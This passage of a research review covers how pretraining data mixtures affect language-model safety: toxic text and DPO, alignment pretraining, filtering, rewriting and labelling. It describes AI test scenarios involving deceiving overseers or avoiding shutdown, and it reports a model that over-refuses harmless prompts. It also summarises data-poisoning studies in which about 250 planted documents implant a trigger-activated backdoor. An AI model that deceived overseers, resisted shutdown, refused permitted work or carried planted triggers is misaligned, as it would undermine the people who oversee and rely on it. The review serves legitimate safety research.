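DPO lowered the clean model's Toxigen score only slightly, from 41.40 to 38.86. The model with 10% 4chan text started worse, at 49.50, but fell to 27.45. After DPO, scores were about 1.1 points lower on Toxigen and 1.7 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts for each percentage point of 4chan text, up to 10%. After SFT, the 10% model also scored lower than the clean model, but by less than two points on Toxigen and just over two on RealToxicityPrompts.

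Cutting 4chan's share of the pretraining data from 20% to 10% would have made the model less toxic both before and after DPO. Cutting it from 10% to zero would have made the base model less toxic but the model after DPO more toxic. This complicates weighting by risk, because sources that developers consider risky usually make up less than 10% of the data.

Simpler methods gave similar results. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid toxic content, the clean model scored 32.12 on Toxigen and the 10% model scored 29.07. Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering brought the clean model to 36.30 and the 10% model to 16.25, and barely reduced how well either predicted ordinary text. Strong steering brought the 10% model down to 2.63, but it worsened that model's prediction of ordinary text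 noticeably more than the clean model's.

The 10% model had a smaller advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and on 38.5% with the 10% model. With so few requests, this gap could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

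### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. A language model represents many features of text as directions in its activation space. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for a useful feature, a developer cannot suppress toxicity without damaging the useful feature. Training on more toxic text might give toxicity a direction of its own.

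They first tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, so the result runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same or exactly opposite direction). One group of features had high entanglement when it was made rare in the training data. As more examples were added, its entanglement fell towards the average of the other features, about 0.8.

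The experiments on the real models used a probe on each attention head (a small component that combines information from different parts of a text). A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's activations. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average, and more of them were especially accurate. This matters because steering acted only on the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

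The probe results fit the explanation but do not establish it. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, and the comparison left out the 10% model, which gave the best results under steering. A more accurate probe also shows only that information about toxicity is available in the activations, not that DPO works by using it. The models may instead have learned 4chan as a distinct style, which DPO could suppress as a whole. That advantage might not extend to a historical archive where abusive passages look much like the surrounding text.

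Models can also learn to separate safe from harmful text more cleanly without added toxic text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources fixed and started removing or rephrasing harmful content after 0, 20 or 60% of the training tokens. The earlier these measures began, the better probes separated safe from harmful examples. But better separation did not always mean safer output, since with ordinary text generation the models were often most robust when the measures began after 20% or 60% of training.

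The reversal was found with one toxic forum, one size of model and two runs per mixture. This is enough evidence to show that a developer cannot judge a mixture from its base model alone, but it is a weak reason to add toxic text deliberately. Li and colleagues say that practitioners should find the right amount by experiment.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Reducing the weight of risky text also leaves room for more benign text, which may have its own effect. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems misbehaving makes it more likely to misbehave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better data in an annealing phase they call midtraining. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about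 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the researchers had used to generate the documents. Every model received the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO.

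| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good behaviour added in a final billion tokens | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
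| Bad behaviour added in a final billion tokens | 74% | 46% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering out discussion of AI did. It also reduced them on the 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, from 40% to 6% in the base model. The difference shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Adding the examples also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

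When the bad examples were spread throughout training, they made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it was better than a model trained with no added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the reason may resemble Li and colleagues' explanation for toxicity. When they added the bad examples only near the end, the harm survived post-training. This is a reason to keep risky text out of the annealing phase, but the last two rows of bad examples don't test timing alone, because half the text in the final billion tokens was synthetic, so the model read it in a far more concentrated form.

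The filtered model comes closest to changing the mixture at a fixed token budget. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with repeats from the remaining documents. The model still trained on 500 billion tokens in that stage, but only 453.5 billion were unique, so it saw each one about 1.1 times on average. Its rate of misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points. But the researchers removed individual documents by topic rather than reweighting whole sources.

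These results also give little evidence that repeating arbitrary harmless text makes a model safer. The successful documents described nearly the same kind of dilemma as the test, with roughly 2,800 documents for each question in the table. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, the results were much worse. Municipal council documents are even less related to the behaviour in question. Repeating them might dilute toxic text, but they contain no examples of an AI choosing well. Because each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, the researchers trained only one of each, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

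### Whether the effect survives later training

The post-training that Tice and colleagues used was simpler than what large developers do now. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test on a reasoning model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, trained another on the same amount of their bad examples, and left a third unchanged. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

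On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On realistic conversations and multi-step tasks where the model acts on its own, the good and bad examples had no consistent effect. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. Both kinds of text improved some conversation scores, so training on text about the subject may have helped more than training on examples of good conduct.

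Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiments, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which similar effects lasted through reinforcement learning, but its own experiments show that later data can easily override them.

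Researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two goals conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour saving money, it followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

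This tested a learned preference, and toxic language may be more or less persistent. Still, a developer who relies on the mixture for safety has to check that post-training data do not reverse its effect, because a few hundred carelessly chosen examples could affect outputs more than a large change in sampling weights.

Safety text seems to have a more lasting effect when it resembles what post-training is meant to teach. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) filled the last 500 million tokens of pretraining with either web text or text about safety. After SFT and DPO, the models trained on safety text lost less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their loss scores were 7.2 on one set of requests and 35.7 on another, compared with 11.8 and 51.2 for the models trained on web text.

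The safety corpus held only 219 million tokens, so filling the window took about 2.3 passes through it. The researchers therefore also trained models on a single pass. These scored 7.9 and 35.3, almost the same as the models trained on repeated passes, so repeating the text added little to the benefit of including it.

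## When a small share of harmful text is still enough

Giving a source less weight works as a safeguard only if the source's influence falls with its share. Suppose a model trains once on each of 100 million documents, a million of them from a risky source. If the developer cuts that source to a tenth of its weight and fills the gap with safe text, the source's share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the model still trains on 100,000 documents from it. Some kinds of harm should shrink a great deal after such a cut, but others may hardly change, because 100,000 documents can be enough to teach the model a rare behaviour.

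General tone probably improves as the share falls. The toxicity of base models rose fairly steadily with the share of 4chan text, up to a point, and damage to overall language quality follows a smooth curve too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

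damage ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

A tenfold cut in the share therefore divides the damage by 10^a. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share, so a tenfold cut would make the damage a hundred times smaller. The exponent they measured was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time, so a developer cannot apply one model's exponent to another.

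A model may produce harmful output even when the share of harmful training data is zero. Friedrich and colleagues found that their image generator still had an unsafe output rate of 16.6% at that share when trained on synthetic images. They tested whether the synthetic images explained this, but the rate rose to 23.1% with real images.

### Facts and the critical share

The factual knowledge that models gain from a source can disappear abruptly as the source's share of the training data falls. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* tested this by training models on a mixture of educational web text and generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The models were then asked to complete sentences about each person. The table shows how a 70-million-parameter model did after training on 32 billion tokens,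 with 320,000 biographies in the mixture.

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model learned essentially nothing at a share of 20%. Its accuracy was still near zero after the researchers extended that run to 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had read each biography about 3,000 times.

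They argue that a model has limited capacity and that training allocates it to whatever reduces total prediction error most, which they compare to packing a knapsack with the items that give the most value for their weight. Web text contains some patterns that are very useful for prediction and many more that are less useful. A small model has not yet learned all the very useful ones, and learning those reduces its error more than storing the birthday of someone the text rarely mentions. A larger model has already learned them and gains less from each further pattern, so rare facts become worth storing.

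The argument also predicts where the threshold lies. If *M* is the model's capacity, the error on web text roughly follows this curve:

error on web text = C + A × M^(−α)

The benefit of one more unit of capacity is the slope of this curve, α × A × M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. The benefit of storing facts instead is proportional to the source's share of the mixture multiplied by *p*, the frequency of each fact within the source. Setting the two benefits equal gives the critical share, when that share is small:

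critical share ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

To test this, the researchers varied how often different biographies appeared and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size learned them. The theory predicted that this threshold would fall with model size with an exponent of about 1.28, and they measured 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. If the same rule held up to the size of GPT-NL, which has 26 billion parameters, the threshold would be about 43 times lower than for a model with one billion. In three families of open models, larger models also reliably answered questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects.

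Dangerous knowledge is the harm that fits this pattern best. Cutting hazardous text could prevent a model from learning a hazardous fact at all if the cut takes that fact below the threshold, but may achieve little otherwise. The same jump appeared in tests of whether models could learn to calculate the slope of a line, so procedures may have thresholds too. The threshold falls as models grow, so finding that a small test model learned nothing hazardous from a source is poor evidence that a large one won't.

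How the developer cuts the weight also matters. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share. The researchers then removed half of the biographies but kept the share at 20%, so the model read each remaining one twice as often. It answered 37% of the questions correctly. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was 1.2%.

Suppose a developer wants to halve the weight of a source that the model would have read four times. Reading all of it twice halves the frequency of every fact, which could take all of them below the threshold for learning. Discarding half of the documents and reading the rest four times removes some facts completely but leaves others as learnable as before. Reading everything twice is safer if the threshold is between two and four readings, and discarding half is safer if it is below two, but developers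 will rarely know where the threshold is.

Below the threshold, a model may produce false information instead of declining to answer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) cites an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles in which a model of about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. When models had not learned a person's profile, they generated a fluent but false one. Cutting a source that contains personal data could therefore lead a model to output an invented address instead of the real one, which may still harm the person named.

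Real sources will rarely show such a clean jump. The biographies all have the same format and are about equally hard to learn, whereas a newspaper archive contains many kinds of facts, some of which also appear in other sources. Each fact would have its own threshold, so the archive could seem to lose influence gradually.

### Memorised passages and the size of the corpus

Verbatim recall depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Smaller sets of inserted text used fewer of these levels. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus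 and 0.016% of the larger.

For the same number of repetitions, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test than those trained on the smaller corpus. The larger models memorised more than the smaller ones and needed fewer repetitions to do so. After four repetitions, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was measurably better at predicting inserted Wikipedia passages, but it only began to reproduce them word for word at 16. At 16 repetitions, it could also fill in a missing personal detail with almost 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

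These results support down-weighting to protect personal data. Wei and colleagues lowered the share by adding other text, which left the number of repetitions unchanged. A developer with a fixed token budget who lowers a source's upsampling factor from 16 to 4 reduces both the share and the repetitions, and both changes should reduce memorisation. GPT-NL's model was trained on its Dutch text about seven times on average, which is between the number of repetitions at which Wei and colleagues first saw an effect and the number at which exact copying began. But Wei and colleagues used smaller models trained on different text, so seven repetitions are not necessarily safe.

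The upsampling factor also understates repetition when the same detail appears in several documents. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. With many repetitions, the larger model answered better from a name alone after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. Removing duplicate documents would not catch this kind of repetition.

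Memorisation also depends on when the model reads the text. In six further runs with the smaller model, Wei and colleagues restricted the insertions to particular parts of training. The finished model had not retained the insertions when they all came in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A developer could therefore reduce leaks by placing risky sources early, though the model would probably also forget much of the useful information in those sources, including the cultural history for which GPT-NL kept its archives.

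### Planted behaviours and the number of documents

Planted behaviours are the clearest case in which a tiny share can be enough. An attacker places documents in the training data so that the model behaves in a chosen way when a particular phrase, called a trigger, appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the data. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless.

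Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold with little effect on the result. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the effect of the additional clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered most. They found the same for another planted behaviour, switching from English to German, when they varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%.

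A source's weight still matters, because cutting it also cuts the number of documents the model trains on. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 1,000 of the risky source's million documents teach the same behaviour. After the tenfold cut, the model trains on about 100 of them, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' test. If 10,000 documents teach it, about 1,000 remain, which is four times the number that was enough in that test.

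Cutting a source's weight has even less effect if the source was originally repeated. Reducing its upsampling factor from 10 to 1 also lowers its weight to a tenth, but the model still trains on every document in it once.

There is no universal safe number of harmful examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which researchers tried to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that uses software tools. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model never learned the behaviour reliably from fewer than 750, and the behaviour became common only from about 1,000. *Homeopathic Learning* also found that a minimum number of planted examples was necessary, however many clean ones the researchers added.

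Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted behaviours can survive realistic post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The effect was stronger in larger models, and they could still measure a planted behaviour when the planted text was 0.0005% of the corpus.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, using a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron in which the planted share matters, but only weakly. If the share is 16 times smaller, the trigger must be twice as strong when the neuron can learn its own features, and four times as strong when its features are fixed.

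One fine-tuning study seems to support the opposite view. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained models on mixtures of benign answers and answers that complied with harmful requests, then calculated a score from the change in each model's parameters. The share of harmful answers explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this score, while the number of harmful answers explained 61% to 76%.

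The two results seem compatible, because Bao and colleagues trained every model for the same 100 steps of 16 examples each, or 1,600 readings in total. A harmful share of 20% meant about 320 harmful readings, whether the dataset contained 10 different harmful examples or 40. Their result suggests that, for general compliance, the total number of harmful readings matters more than the number of different examples. When the amount of training is fixed, that total is proportional to the share. Their score describes the model's parameters rather than its answers, although it rose with the success rate of attacks on the models.

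### Slanted claims in ordinary prose

Unlike trigger phrases, one-sided claims are common in ordinary text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small amounts of such text change a model's preferences. For each of three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, the researchers added short exchanges that favoured one company. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

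The table shows the results for Graf and colleagues' smallest and largest models, in percentage points above the result for a model trained without the slanted text. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the approximate number of slanted tokens is calculated from that ratio.

| Model size | Slanted share | Slanted tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
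| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the larger base model, cutting the slanted share from 0.1% to 0.01% made almost no difference, and cutting it a hundredfold left more than half of the effect. The number of slanted tokens predicts the shift much better than their share does. About half a million slanted tokens moved the larger model by 11.2 points, and about a quarter of a million moved the smaller one by 9.5, although their share was ten times higher in the smaller model. The effect levelled off above a few million tokens.

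Most of the shift in the larger model disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples. When Graf and colleagues wrote the slanted text without labels marking the question and answer, the base model still shifted by 18.2 points at the highest share, but no measurable shift remained after fine-tuning. Slanted text that looks like ordinary prose may therefore matter less in a finished assistant than in a base model.

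Misinformation can have an effect at similarly small shares. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

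### Applying these results to ordinary harmful text

Planted documents all repeat one association, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. Ordinary harmful text is much more varied. An archive may contain thousands of insults aimed at different groups in different words, alongside other sources that describe the same groups fairly. A model might need far more than 250 such documents to learn a prejudice, or it might learn the prejudice from text that no classifier would flag. No known experiment has measured how many ordinary harmful documents it takes to teach a model a prejudice.

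A widespread attitude, such as contempt for colonised peoples, is probably closer to Graf and colleagues' slanted claims than to a trigger phrase. If one in a thousand of the 1.7 billion tokens in GPT-NL's Dutch archives belonged to passages expressing that attitude, training on the archives seven times would expose the model to 11.9 million such tokens, and training on them four times would expose it to 6.8 million. The effect on Graf and colleagues' largest model had already levelled off at both amounts. If a model of GPT-NL's size behaved similarly, cutting the repetitions from seven to four would leave the attitude almost unchanged in the base model, even though the archives' share of the training text would fall by more than 40%.

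## Choosing between down-weighting, removing, rewriting and labelling

If a model learns nearly as much prejudice from four passes over an archive as from seven, its developer may prefer to treat the harmful passages directly. Developers can remove those passages, rewrite them, label them, or keep them in the input without training the model to generate them. Researchers have tested each of these treatments by training models with and without it.

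### Removing documents

Developers usually remove risky text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from all the model's pretraining text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the data for an open-weight model. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge what such filtering achieves.

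In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon by filtering the pretraining data. Software first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and selected which to remove. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

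The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in an annealing phase. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. For a third, they used the classifier on the annealing data, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same total number of tokens.

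The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subject when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the models a list of options. Their general knowledge and common sense did not measurably decline. They also resisted learning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about it, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training could withstand.

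Removing data does not stop a model from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

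A study at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests.

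Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy in testing can be a poor guide to how well it filters real data. They compared six classifiers on synthetic documents, and a large language model given written instructions was the most accurate. But when they added it as a second check on real data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents did not resemble real ones.

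### Removing single tokens

A document filter may delete a whole article because of one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring knowledge they wanted to keep. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, filtering tokens preserved more of the model's biology knowledge than filtering documents.

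With the medical tokens blanked out, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

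For dangerous knowledge, the trend favours removal over down-weighting, because down-weighting becomes less reliable as models grow, while removal has so far become more effective. How well removal works still depends on how much the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more thorough filters and whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending a computer system.

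Removing a subject from the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model whose data was filtered by document refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering helps because the model only has to notice unfamiliar words. That would not work for toxic language, since most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

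Some developers want to give trusted users access to dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers such knowledge into particular parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters to get a second model without the knowledge from the same training run. The researchers have tested the method only on models of up to 254 million parameters, with harmless subjects such as Spanish.

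### Why removal works less well on behaviour

Removing harmful text can make a model easier to misuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), using a classifier whose false alarms an earlier section described, and trained models on several versions of the text. They then gave every model safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken that training. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

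| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals written from pages scored 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons written from the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful text | about 8% |

Training on the safest pages alone gave the worst result. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both these findings and their own. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can keep it from the model. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can develop them from almost any text, and it may need to see harmful examples to learn to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge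 than on narrow behaviours.

Models can also infer harmful knowledge from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because patients ask about side effects, and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to hurt another person. When they removed only the second kind of sentence, the models could still work out many harmful answers from the first. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time when the attacker supplied the first word of the answer, and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing both kinds of sentence brought these rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

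Removal is therefore best for dangerous facts in specialised documents and for sources that a developer can easily do without. Historical archives fit neither description. GPT-NL kept its archives for what they record about Dutch culture, and a filter that deleted every offensive article would delete much of the evidence of how colonial officials wrote about the people they ruled. A student who asked the model about colonial attitudes could then get a vague or invented answer.

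### Rewriting

Rewriting is meant to keep the information while changing how the text presents it. For SafeLM, a language model turned pages scored 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. It turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons. The rewritten web text alone is more than 100 billion tokens, which is expensive to generate. SafeLM did about as well on general tests as a model trained on ordinary web text.

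An example from Maini and colleagues shows how rewriting historical material can go wrong. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the three Black victims still hanging. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The published excerpt leaves out the year, the city and the number of victims, and it describes people hanging from trees, although the original doesn't mention trees. A model trained only on the rewritten page would learn that lynching was wrong but would learn little about the Duluth lynchings.

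In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) change less of the text. They use a language model to find the toxic spans in a document and rewrite only those, preserving the meaning. They report that models trained on the result are less toxic. This method would keep the names and dates in an archive. But the wording of an old article is part of what makes it useful to historians, and replacing its slurs gives a false picture of how its author wrote. An archive's owner might be more willing to accept rewritten copies alongside the originals than as replacements.

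Rewriting is a poor way to handle text that contains dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model fill biology papers with errors, then added the results to their training data, hoping to confuse anyone who tried to extract the real facts. Models trained this way often scored higher on the dangerous subject than models trained on filtered text alone, perhaps because the false papers still taught them its vocabulary. In an artificial world created by Li, Tang and colleagues, rewriting the harmful sentences left the model easier to attack than removing them did.

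SafeLM's protection also looks weaker in other researchers' tests. After Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own models, although Maini and colleagues had not found this problem on a different test. When Minder and colleagues replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, unnecessary refusals fell to 17%, but attacks succeeded more often.

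### Labelling the text or its source

A label leaves the original text in place and gives the model a signal to associate with it. SafeLM's developers inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages. During generation, the software looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag. Sam and colleagues found that this kind of generation is easier to steer towards safe text when safety measures start at the beginning of pretraining. In Maini and colleagues' own comparison, about 30% of attacks succeeded when they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, against about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining text.

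A developer can also label documents by source, without looking for harmful passages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the address of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model takes the address as input but is not trained to predict it. The final 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

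A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion. In a toxicity test, the models wrote 4,096 short texts, either with no prompt or after Wikipedia's web address. When prompted with the address, the MeCo model had a toxicity score several times lower than an ordinary model with no prompt. Adding 4chan's address made the MeCo model worse at answering ordinary questions.

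MeCo needs no classifier and adds almost no compute to training. Scrambled web addresses work too, because the label mainly groups documents by source. GPT-NL's developers could therefore label each archive with its title and year. The evidence does not yet show that this would protect users, because Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use provocative prompts in their toxicity test. A user who controls the whole prompt can also add any label they like.

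Minder and colleagues' method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, adds comments to documents instead of labels. A language model reads part of a document and writes a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a written set of values. The reflections go into about 10% of the documents, half harmful and half benign by token count. The model being trained cannot use a reflection to predict the text that follows it, so it still learns to continue the document as its author did.

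Their main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Including reflections from the start of pretraining lowered the share of risky choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points. Adding them only near the end did not reduce risky choices, but it did make the model harder to jailbreak. On all three of the researchers' alignment tests, the models with reflections from the start also did better than a model trained to ignore every document the classifier rated 3 or higher.

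Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours for 51 million documents and added only 0.55% to the training text. But the effect depends on later training. The improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers used the same voice and values as the reflections. After further training on chemistry lessons, direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time on every model, up from about 2%. Mixing in 5% safety examples reversed this.

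Li, Tang and colleagues use the simplest labels, marking text as safe or unsafe after about every hundred words. Their model learns to label its own output the same way and to stop when the label is unsafe. It resisted attacks better than SafeLM, but only while the developer controlled how people fine-tuned and ran it. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with that control and 79.5% without it, so the method offers little protection for a model that anyone can download.

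### Reading without imitating

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to understand a sentence and to produce it at the same time. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate the two by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, the loss is:

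ordinary token: −log *p*

risky token, masked: 0

risky token, penalised: −log(1 − *p*)

Masking doesn't reward the model for predicting a slur correctly. The penalised version raises the loss as the model gives the slur a higher probability, from 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to about 2.3 at 0.9. Under both methods, the slur stays in the input while the model learns to predict the harmless words that follow, so training still encourages it to learn what the slur means.

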